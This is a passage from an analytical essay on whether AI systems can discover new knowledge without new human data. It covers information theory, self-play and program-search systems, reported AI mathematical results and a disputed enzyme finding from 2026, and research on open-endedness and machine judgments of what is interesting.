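AI can get much of what the archive lacks through new observation alone. Software changes with every release, but an AI agent can install the new version, run it and see which commands fail. Satellites and price feeds record other changes. AI may not need Hayek's shipper to know which ships have free space if shipping lines publish their capacity automatically. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI models will have to learn from such observations, and from experiments, to surpass what people know about the real world.

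Learning a tacit skill depends only partly on new human data. Cameras and motion sensors can record a baker's hands without any written explanation, but the recording is still human data. Once someone has decided what good bread is, a robot that can bake and measure the result could learn by practice instead.

People still have to be asked what they want, because old records are a poor guide when preferences change. If a town has to decide what to do with an empty school, earlier surveys can suggest what residents might want, but residents may not have formed a view until the question came up. A random sample of only 1,000 residents is enough to estimate the share who favour a plan to within about three percentage points, whether the town has 50,000 inhabitants or 5 million.

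## What computation can discover without new data

A town's residents know things about their own wishes that a machine could not work out through more computation. But much of the archive of human-generated data, including theorems, chess analysis, engineering tables and computer programs, consists largely of conclusions people drew from what they already knew. A machine with enough computation might reach the same conclusions by itself and then go further, although a simple argument from information theory seems to rule that out.

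### The argument that processing adds nothing

Suppose a fair coin lands in the next room and a friend with poor eyesight shouts the result, which she gets right 90 percent of the time. Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equal odds. Her shout carries 0.53 bits about the coin. You can copy the shout a thousand times or give it to a very capable AI, but nothing computed from it alone can carry more than 0.53 bits about the coin.

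The general rule is the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I(X; Y) is the information that Y carries about X. Let X be the state of the world, Y the archive and Z the output of a model trained on nothing else. The output can't carry more information about the world than the archive does, and neither can the output of any later model trained on it.

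A second version of the argument does without probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The first million digits of pi have a low complexity because a few lines of code can print them, whereas a million coin tosses almost always need a program about as long as the list. For any computable function f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + constant.

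A computer can print f(x) by running the shortest program for x and then applying f to the result. The Kolmogorov complexity of f(x) is therefore at most that of x plus that of f, plus a constant for the instructions that join the two steps. If x is the archive of human data and f is the whole procedure of training a model and generating text, then apart from the constant, the output is at most as complex as the archive and the code together. Random draws during sampling make the output more complex, but they carry no information about the world.

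Both results are correct, and they explain why a closed loop of models can at best preserve what the first model learned about Ethiopian customs. Whether they also rule out a closed system proving a new theorem depends on what counts as information.

### Why a proof can still be news

Both measures treat every consequence of the data as already known. In 1952 the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed measuring the information in a statement by the possibilities it rules out. The premises of a valid argument rule out everything that its conclusion does, so on this measure a proof never adds information. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction, because people plainly learn things from proofs.

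Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number above 2. A program that finds a proof would fit in a few hundred lines. It needs a short list of axioms, a routine that checks whether a text is a valid proof, and the statement of the theorem. It goes through every possible text in order of length and prints the first that proves the theorem. The shortest proof therefore has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most a few hundred lines of code, hardly more than that of the axioms.

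Yet mathematicians needed more than 350 years to find a proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in 2026 a swarm of Anthropic's AI agents spent 11 days just translating the known argument into a form that a computer can check, and that the result was about 13 million lines long. The short program would never reach the proof in practice. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1699 texts of 1,000 characters, and the proof is far longer.

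Logical depth, which the physicist and computer scientist Charles Bennett defined in 1988, is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from a program close to the shortest one. A list of coin tosses is shallow because its shortest program contains the list, and a million ones in a row are shallow because the program is short and fast. Bennett's example of a deeper object was an almanac of the positions of the moon and planets. It holds no more information than the laws of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the calculation.

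In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measure how much information a predictor with limited computation can use. They fix a set of allowed predictors, such as all programs that finish within a minute on a laptop. The usable information in Y about X is how much Y lowers the average penalty of the best allowed predictor of X. If every predictor is allowed, this equals Shannon mutual information, and processing Y cannot increase it (the data-processing inequality). If computation is limited, processing Y can increase its usable information.

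Suppose a laptop has the axioms and one minute to judge 100 conjectures, half of them provable and half refutable, in no obvious pattern. It can only guess, so its log loss is 1 bit per conjecture. If someone supplies a proof or disproof of each, short enough for the laptop to check in time, the loss falls to zero. The proofs and disproofs therefore provide 100 bits of usable information but no ordinary (Shannon) information, because every answer already follows from the axioms.

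Human-generated data includes both observations, which computation cannot replace, and finished calculations, which a machine could in principle redo. How much it can redo in practice depends on how well it searches.

### Search under fixed rules

The first convincing demonstration came from board games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go only by playing against itself. Its neural network estimated which moves in a position were good and who would win. Before each move, a search used the network to explore 1,600 continuations, which usually led to a better move than the network alone would have chosen. The network then trained on the search's choices and the results of the games. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that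 had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It had rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played its own variants more often.

For Go, people supplied the rules, the scoring, the search algorithm and the fact that a rotated or mirrored board is equivalent to the original. This is enough for a program to make discoveries without new data, because the rules let it simulate any game exactly and determine who won.

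In mathematics and programming, a search needs some way to judge which attempts are worth making, and human writing is a good source of that judgment. FunSearch, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), uses a language model to propose programs and a separate program to score them. One of its problems was to find the largest possible cap set in a grid of 6,561 points, each with eight coordinates that can be 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, where lines wrap around the edges of the grid.

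1. Researchers write a program that builds a cap set by taking the points in order of priority and adding each one that keeps the set valid. They also write the scoring rule, which is the size of the finished set.
2. Researchers supply a trivial first version of the priority function, which ranks all points equally.
3. The system picks two earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and short code, and puts them in a prompt with the better one last.
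4. A language model, which learned to program from code that people wrote, writes a further version.
5. The system runs the new version, discards it if it crashes, takes too long or builds an invalid set, and stores it with its score otherwise.
6. The system repeats steps 3 to 5 about a million times in several separate populations of programs. Every few hours it deletes the worst half of the populations and restarts them from good programs in the others.

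FunSearch found a cap set, a set of points with no three on a line, that has 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. There are more than 10^778 ways to choose 512 points from 6,561, but checking one choice takes only 130,816 lookups, because any two points determine the third point on their line. The language model did not train during the search, so all the guidance specific to this problem came from the scores. In a related search, the mathematicians noticed a symmetry in one of the resulting programs and rebuilt the search around it, which produced better results.

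AlphaEvolve (2025), Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, edits whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known solution in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. Researchers had to provide an automatic way to score solutions to each problem.

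In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues also let the model choose its own tasks. One language model both proposes and solves small programming puzzles. The solver may have to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter checks the answers. The solver earns a reward for each correct answer, and the proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver never succeeds. A puzzle that the solver gets right one time in eight therefore earns the proposer 0.875, while one it always gets right earns nothing.

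The "zero" in the name refers only to the training tasks. The model had already learned to read, write and program from human text, and people chose the three types of puzzle. The method also depends on the interpreter to check answers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar loop for mathematical questions that no program could check, and took the solver's most frequent answer as the correct one. Over three rounds, the share of these answers that were right fell from 79 to 63 percent as the questions became harder. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) pointed to another weakness, that a proposer and a solver with the same knowledge can learn little from each other. Its proposer drew questions from documents that the solver could not see, which worked better than self-play without documents but meant that the method relied on existing text for its material.

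### What AI proved in 2026

An unsolved mathematical problem is a clean test of discovery, since no solution can be in the training data. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 such problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. To solve one, an AI must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Five AI systems attempted the set at its launch in September, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, solved 2 of the 68.

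In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each system had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The systems had no internet access but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. People had supplied the questions, the literature and the checking software, but nobody helped once an attempt began. By 29 October, people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

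That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model answered about 9 percent of them. The average result used as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model.

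The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Quanta Magazine reported that about a third of the results had formal proofs, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave a figure of about 42 percent of the main results in late November. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious. Mathematicians also want more than correctness. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

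A larger claim followed on 20 November, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the most famous open conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean proof has 17.4 million lines (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Reading it at one line a second would take more than six months without sleep, so trust in it depends on the checking software and on the much shorter statement of what it proves. The Lean community has confirmed the proof, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (thezvi).

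That post also reproduces Alpöge's account of who did what. He was combining two ideas, one of them new, in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the right analogous case. After that, he writes, Claude far outpaced him. In this collaboration, a person with rare expertise chose the direction, and it is not known whether the model would have found it alone.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that certain easily defined algebraic expressions cannot be calculated efficiently. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two papers establish different lower bounds on the work required. This suggests that their arguments are distinct, which is some evidence that anyone with the existing literature and enough computation could have reached the result. Anthropic's proof passed three independently written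 checkers, but no full review by human experts was on record when Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) appeared.

A correct formal proof can still prove something other than what its publisher announced. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI says the model may have found two. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a common assumption about how slow certain computations must be. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by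 Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's machine-checked version covers a weaker theorem than the one it announced, and AI models checked Anthropic's formal proof against its printed one.

OpenAI also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists mathematically. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the proof establishes only a weak kind of existence, which is explicitly insufficient on its own under the rules of the million-dollar prize for the problem. A proof checker cannot catch such gaps, because it does not compare the formal statement with the question mathematicians meant to ask. Somebody has to make that comparison. It takes much less work than finding the proof, and other software may come to do it well.

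Computation can also correct published research. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that spans tens of thousands of pages and that no single person had fully understood. According to Quanta Magazine, the company says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

### Facts that somebody has to observe

None of these results is a contingent fact. OpenAI's announcement on Yang–Mills theory also claimed the existence of "completions of the Standard Model", the current theory of particles. According to the same blog post, this probably means something like minimal SU(5), a theory from the 1970s that predicts that protons occasionally decay. Physicists watched thousands of tonnes of water in underground tanks and saw no decay at anything like the predicted rate. A machine could prove that such a theory is mathematically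 sound, but it could not learn from the proof that nature doesn't follow it.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that developers have nearly used up the high-quality human data. They believe that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what those data contain, so future systems should learn mostly from their own experience, acting over months or years and observing what happens. Their example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, which started from about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

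Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the world, such as the measured strength of a new material or a student's exam result, because a system that learns from an expert's predictions does not surpass the expert's standard. A person may still supply the measurement, for example by eating a cake and saying whether it was good, because they are reporting an experience rather than predicting one.

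This argument is compatible with the data-processing inequality, because experience is new data. But some kinds of experience take much longer to gather than others. AlphaProof practised on formal proofs, where a computer can check a step in a fraction of a second. A trial of a new drug takes years, and a robot can't build a thousand bridges to test their designs.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes several limits on progress that would remain even if intelligence were plentiful. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where even ingenious theorists lack the measurements to choose between their theories. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, laws and habits slow things down, and physical laws set absolute limits.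 He expects AI to help overcome many of these obstacles over time, and guesses that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed to answer a question, but only up to a point. Suppose one of 1,000 water samples contains a contaminant, and a test takes a week. Testing the samples one at a time takes about 500 weeks on average. A better plan is to number the samples in binary, which takes ten digits, and mix ten pools, one for each digit position, so that each pool contains every sample with a 1 in that position. The ten tests can run at the same time, and after one week their results give the number of the contaminated sample. No plan can guarantee an answer with fewer than ten tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 cases. Amodei's forecast assumes, in effect, that much of biology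 is still closer to testing one sample at a time than to the pooled plan. That seems plausible for laboratory work, and less so for trials in which patients have to take a drug for years.

### A disputed enzyme

Biology also has large stores of measurements that nobody has examined closely, so a machine can find something new in them without a new experiment. Anthropic announced such a finding on 23 September 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the company had asked Claude to search a database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and narrowed the candidates to 20. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria.

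The enzyme system that Anthropic's Claude model spotted, which the company called ART, resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's scientists wrote the initial instructions and carried out the laboratory experiments, and that the system's function remains unknown. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* explains that the company acknowledges earlier research had identified the enzyme itself and claims to have discovered only the pattern beside it.

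Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years and had found the repeats more than a year earlier. They had not published, but they had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. In *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026), Mestre says he is concerned that Anthropic used this information to train later models.

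Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on the system, that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. The claim about training is hard to reconcile with the company's summary for Claude Opus 5, which lists chats that users allowed the company to use, unless the claim refers to a different model. Weeks earlier, two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, had made a similar complaint. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied, according to Infobae.

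No public evidence shows that Mestre's work reached Claude before it made the discovery. His dated files could show that his group found the pattern first, but not where Claude got the idea. Only Anthropic can search its training data for his manuscripts, and it has not described the exact prompts it used. If Claude found the pattern unaided, its agents needed less than a day with existing sequences to find what specialists had known and kept to themselves for over a year. If its training data contained Mestre's drafts, the agents may have retrieved a human discovery from new data, and the published finding would look the same.

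## Where standards of what is interesting come from

When Anthropic asked Claude to look for "interesting new examples" of an enzyme, the model had to decide for itself what counted as interesting. Programs that play Go or search for proofs rarely have to make this choice, because people have already picked the game or the conjecture. To keep making discoveries without people, a system needs its own way of choosing what to work on.

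Novelty alone is a poor guide to what is interesting. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that gets stuck rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. Twenty different pieces of cutlery can lie in a row in about 2.4 quintillion orders, so the agent would never run out of new arrangements or move on to other skills, such as cooking.

A search with a fixed goal ends once it reaches the goal, and it may never get there if the useful early steps look unrelated. The best-known evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008, where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. With no set objective, they produced recognisable skulls, butterflies and cars. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that when Woolley and Stanley later made pictures such as the skull an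 explicit target for the same evolutionary algorithm, it could not rediscover them.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces the ancestry of one Picbreeder car back through a frog and an eye to a face. A program that kept only the pictures most like a car would probably have thrown the frog away. Some other methods can reach such targets. Earle and colleagues cite work in which evolution did better when it also rewarded variety.

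### A definition that depends on the observer

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds both new and learnable. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as pictures, theorems or game strategies. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts tries to predict artifact number T, and the loss ℓ(t, T) measures the prediction's error. E stands for the average over chance.

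The system is novel if, for every t and every T after t, there is a still later artifact T′ with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In other words, if the observer stopped learning today, some future artifact would always be harder to predict than any given one before it. The system is learnable if, for every T and any two earlier times t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

This means that seeing more of the history always helps. The system is open-ended for that observer if both conditions hold.

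Suppose each chapter of an endless textbook introduces ten new terms and uses all the earlier ones, and the loss on a chapter is the number of its terms the reader doesn't know. A reader who stopped after chapter 3 finds 20 unknown terms in chapter 5 and 30 in chapter 6. The loss grows in later chapters, so the book is novel. If the reader also reads chapter 4, chapter 5 has only ten unknown terms, so the book is learnable too.

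A television that shows random noise fails the novelty condition. If each pixel is black or white with equal chance, the observer can learn this, but every future frame still takes the same average of 1 bit per pixel to encode. If someone occasionally switches the television to an arbitrary new channel, each switch can surprise the observer, but watching the old channels doesn't help predict the next one, so learnability fails.

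A person who reads a snapshot of Wikipedia in order of difficulty may find it open-ended for a while, because some later articles are harder to predict than any before them and the earlier articles help the reader predict them. Once the reader's memory is full, the articles stop being learnable, since a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the article on the chain rule. On a narrow subject such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader would instead run out of articles, and therefore of novelty.

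For this reason, Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness over a limited period. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants. For about a month of training, it kept acquiring abilities that a human observer would find new, and then the novelty began to level off.

Interestingness enters the definition implicitly, through the observer's loss function. A research student who reads a rival laboratory's papers ignores the font and pays close attention to a new method, so the student's loss function gives no weight to errors in predicting the font. An observer who cared about typography would rank the same papers differently. The definition therefore makes interestingness precise for any given observer, but it doesn't explain why an observer cares about some features and not others. The only constraint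 is that the observer must choose the loss function without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the real artifacts, invent better ones and call the system open-ended.

Hughes and colleagues argue that their definition allows a system to be its own observer. For example, a Go program trained by self-play learns from moves it had not predicted until its own search found them. They also compare such a system to a person whose insights each lead to the next. But what is novel and learnable for the system may not be for other observers. A perfect Go player would find none of the program's strategies new, and an average player would at some point be unable to learn from them. A system that can rewrite itself poses another problem, because it might change its loss function, which the definition requires to be fixed in advance.

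### Choice, distance and compression

On the website Picbreeder, the standard was whatever appealed to the visitor. Each picture came from a small neural network that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour and brightness. The site showed a set of pictures, the visitor picked one or more, and the program produced the next set by randomly changing the networks behind the chosen pictures. Visitors could publish a result, and others could continue from it. The surviving records contain 9,758 published pictures and their ancestry. Sharing the work among many people reduced the fatigue that had cut short earlier experiments, but every step still needed a person to look at the pictures.

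Novelty search, introduced by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, replaces the person who judges what is interesting with a measure of distance between behaviours. The program records what each candidate does, such as where a robot ends up in a maze, and favours candidates that behave unlike any on record. A robot that finds a new dead end scores well even if the exit is on the other side of the maze. A person still has to choose which aspects of behaviour count towards the distance, and a bad choice can let the search fill its records with trivial variations. Zhang and colleagues describe this failure for hand-made measures of novelty in general.

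The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed compression progress, a standard that a learner can calculate for itself. The learner stores its experience as compactly as it can, and an observation is interesting to the extent that it helps the learner find a shorter description of that experience. For example, a thousand digits that look random take about 3,300 bits to store. If the learner discovers that they are the opening digits of pi, it can replace them with a program of a few hundred bits, and its reward is the saving of about 3,000 bits. Seeing the same digits again earns no reward, because there is nothing more to save. Hughes and colleagues also state their own definition in terms of compression. In that version, later artifacts need longer descriptions for a fixed observer, and a longer history makes those descriptions shorter.

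Compression progress gives no reward for watching a noisy television, because random noise can't be compressed. However, it rewards a pattern in bus timetables as much as a pattern in the causes of a disease if both save the same number of bits. A learner with a particular goal would also need some measure of usefulness.

### How OMNI borrows human taste

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about what excites or bores people. Zhang and colleagues drew on this in OMNI, a system that chooses tasks for a reinforcement learning agent. In one setting, OMNI chooses from a fixed list of tasks.

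1. The system tests the agent on the tasks from time to time and keeps two running averages of its success on each, one that reacts quickly and one that reacts slowly. The gap between them shows how fast the agent is improving or forgetting.
2. It gives each task a weight that grows with this gap, so tasks that are too easy or impossible get little practice.
3. It sends a language model a description of the game, a list of what the agent already does well, and the tasks to assess. The model predicts which of them people would find interesting to learn next.
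4. It multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.
5. The agent practises tasks drawn at random in proportion to the weights, and the cycle starts again.

The researchers tried this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They took 15 tasks from the game, such as making a stone pickaxe, and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. If the agent were improving equally fast on all 105 tasks it could complete, it would spend 86 percent of its practice on the boring ones. The multiplier cuts this to about 0.6 percent.

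They also used BabyAI, in which an agent follows instructions in a small grid of rooms, and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. The kitchen had no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 proposed new ones and wrote the code to check whether the agent had done them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned once the agent's success rate reached 20 percent, or 60 percent in the kitchen.

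| Tasks learned | Random tasks | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, the 15 original tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen, unlimited tasks | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks, although it hardly practised them, probably because an agent that can find wood can usually collect more of it. A version that used the researchers' own list of interesting tasks did almost no better than the one that used the language model. This is only limited evidence that the model has human taste, because the boring tasks in Crafter were mostly copies of other tasks with the number changed. Recognising repetition is an important part of taste, but probably the easiest. In the kitchen, the other two methods practised randomly generated tasks that were mostly too hard, so some of OMNI's lead came from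 GPT-4's ability to judge difficulty.

In a successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the language model also compares each new task with the most similar ones in the system's archive and decides whether it is interestingly different, much as a researcher searches the literature before publishing.

Zhang and colleagues expect that a task generator trained to get high ratings from a language model will eventually find tasks that the model wrongly rates highly. They propose correcting the model with further human ratings as often as necessary.

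### Where longer searches stall

More recent systems keep a growing archive of their own results and run for days or weeks. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose archive contains coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. In each round the system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies the logs of its failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. If the new version still works, the system adds it to the archive.

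After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks in a sample of SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the initial agent. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents. The system did worse without the archive, when it always edited the latest version, because a bad edit then made every later one harder. This supports the lesson of the Picbreeder frog, that a search should keep some results that look worse than earlier ones.

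People still supplied the standard by choosing the benchmark and writing the rule for picking agents from the archive, and the system could change neither. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the system rewrite the procedure by which it improves itself. It learned to keep a memory and track its own performance, which helped when the researchers moved it to a different kind of task. The tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the selection rule stayed fixed, and the researchers say they haven't yet shown unbounded improvement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides the search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descent.

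*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a ten-week run, the longest with a detailed record of human help. The researchers asked a single agent to design an unusual kind of image-recognition network, and it ran about 100 experiments. One early idea produced roughly 80 percent of the improvement on a standard set of small images. The agent then made little progress over dozens of experiments, until the researchers gave it access to scientific literature and let it change the code more freely.

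Later Safdar and Saadeldin told the agent to prefer structural ideas to small adjustments, and eventually to propose bold ones. They also listed five example directions, and the agent then tried versions of all five. They attribute most of the agent's caution to their own rule, which kept a change only if it immediately improved the score. They also warn that they changed several things in a single run. The agent might have done as well with the literature from the beginning and no advice about direction.

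Other stalls ended without human advice. In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), a language model looking for better ways to train a small network made three breakthroughs and then spent about 500 experiments on minor variations. A system that also had a statistical estimate of where improvement was likely, with a measure of its uncertainty, got clearly further. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that single agents, parallel agents and cooperating teams all levelled off as their histories grew. When the researchers erased a team's memory and restarted it from its best result, its score began to rise again. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), eight independent runs of the same agent on the same task levelled off at very different scores, and the gaps remained after much more computation.

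These results suggest that many plateaus come from agents sticking to their early ideas rather than from a lack of human taste. In all of these experiments, though, the agents had a score that showed whether starting over had helped.

### Picbreeder without people

Earle and colleagues replaced Picbreeder's visitors with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can interpret images, to run the test without a score. In each session, the model chose a published picture or a random start, selected favourites for 20 generations, and published one picture. The researchers ran 2,000 sessions and repeated the experiment six times.

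They compared the resulting collections with the historical human one. One measure is how well the pictures depict 1,824 everyday objects. The others are how widely the pictures vary in appearance and how widely their captions vary in meaning. Higher scores are better on all of them.

| Who selected the pictures | Everyday objects | Variety of appearance | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
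| The model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The model, with a quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| The model, with 1,000 invented personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Nobody (random selection) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

The model made more recognisable pictures than random selection did, but they were hardly more varied. It kept returning to the same favourites, and some runs filled with near-identical foxes or fishbones. When it could see more of its own recent choices, it published large numbers of soda cans. Giving it 1,000 personalities raised the variety to about the human level, but 10 to 20 percent of those pictures were noisy patterns that scored well without depicting anything. Zhang and colleagues expected this kind of failure when a measure is optimised against. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so greater general ability did not bring better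 taste in this case.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, since thousands of people probably used Picbreeder. Earle and colleagues also designed their measures to capture a quality they had already noticed in the human pictures, and they suggest that human judges check the result.

### Do models judge research ideas as experts do?

In science, taste means judging which problems and methods are worth pursuing. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared scientists' ratings of research ideas with those of three AI systems from 2025. No system's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any dimension, and at 0.35 one set of ratings accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in the other.

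More recent models look better in *IdeaScientist* (2026). Two experts scored 50 machine-written research proposals, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56 with each other. The three best model judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, and the paper concludes that models are a reasonable substitute for experts. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the average of two people's scores contains less random error than one person's scores. A third expert whose scores had a correlation of 0.56 with each of the other two experts' scores would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average. With only 50 proposals, the gap between that figure and the models' correlations could be due to chance.

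Such agreement also depends on how good the experts' judgments are. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared pairs of model-written proposals, and when the two systems had similar overall ratings, the experts preferred the longer proposal 53 to 59 percent of the time. A model trained on these choices could learn a slight bias toward length along with the experts' knowledge.

Models can agree with people on average and still differ from them in other ways. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) surveyed people with a college mathematics background and International Mathematical Olympiad competitors on how interesting they found various problems. Many models broadly agreed with them, but the models mostly failed to reproduce the spread of human opinion, and their reasons for finding a problem interesting matched people's reasons only weakly. A search that relies on models' judgments might lose a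 lot as a result, because the minority who like an odd problem may be the ones who discover something new by pursuing it.

Judging finished proposals may also be easier than producing good ones. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with the work the same research communities published in 2026. The models reached about 26 percent of the human level in matching the papers the communities cited, and 18 percent in matching their ideas. They found the right general topics but seldom the specific approach. This measures how well models anticipate a community, which isn't quite the same as good taste, since a community can follow fashion and overlook a better idea.

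Evidence from competitions, where results can show whether an unusual idea was good, is also unfavourable. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) found that GPT-5's solutions to machine-learning problems were nearly twice as novel as those of human gold medallists but had no more impact.

### Borrowed taste and a standard of one's own

A taste learned from human records may go stale, as facts can. OMNI partly avoids this because its prompt lists what the agent has mastered, so a task stops being new once the agent can do it. But the model's idea of which skills are worth having is fixed by its training, while people change their minds as discoveries make some questions easy and others urgent. Repeated selection makes this worse, because a search guided by a fixed taste will tend to fill up with what that taste already favoured, as Gemini's soda cans illustrate. Similarly, a model trained on checked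 answers ends up at the verifier's standard.

The results of Zhong and colleagues could equally reflect taste that has become outdated or taste that was poor from the start. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the same model the literature of each later year and checking whether its proposals match the field less and less well.

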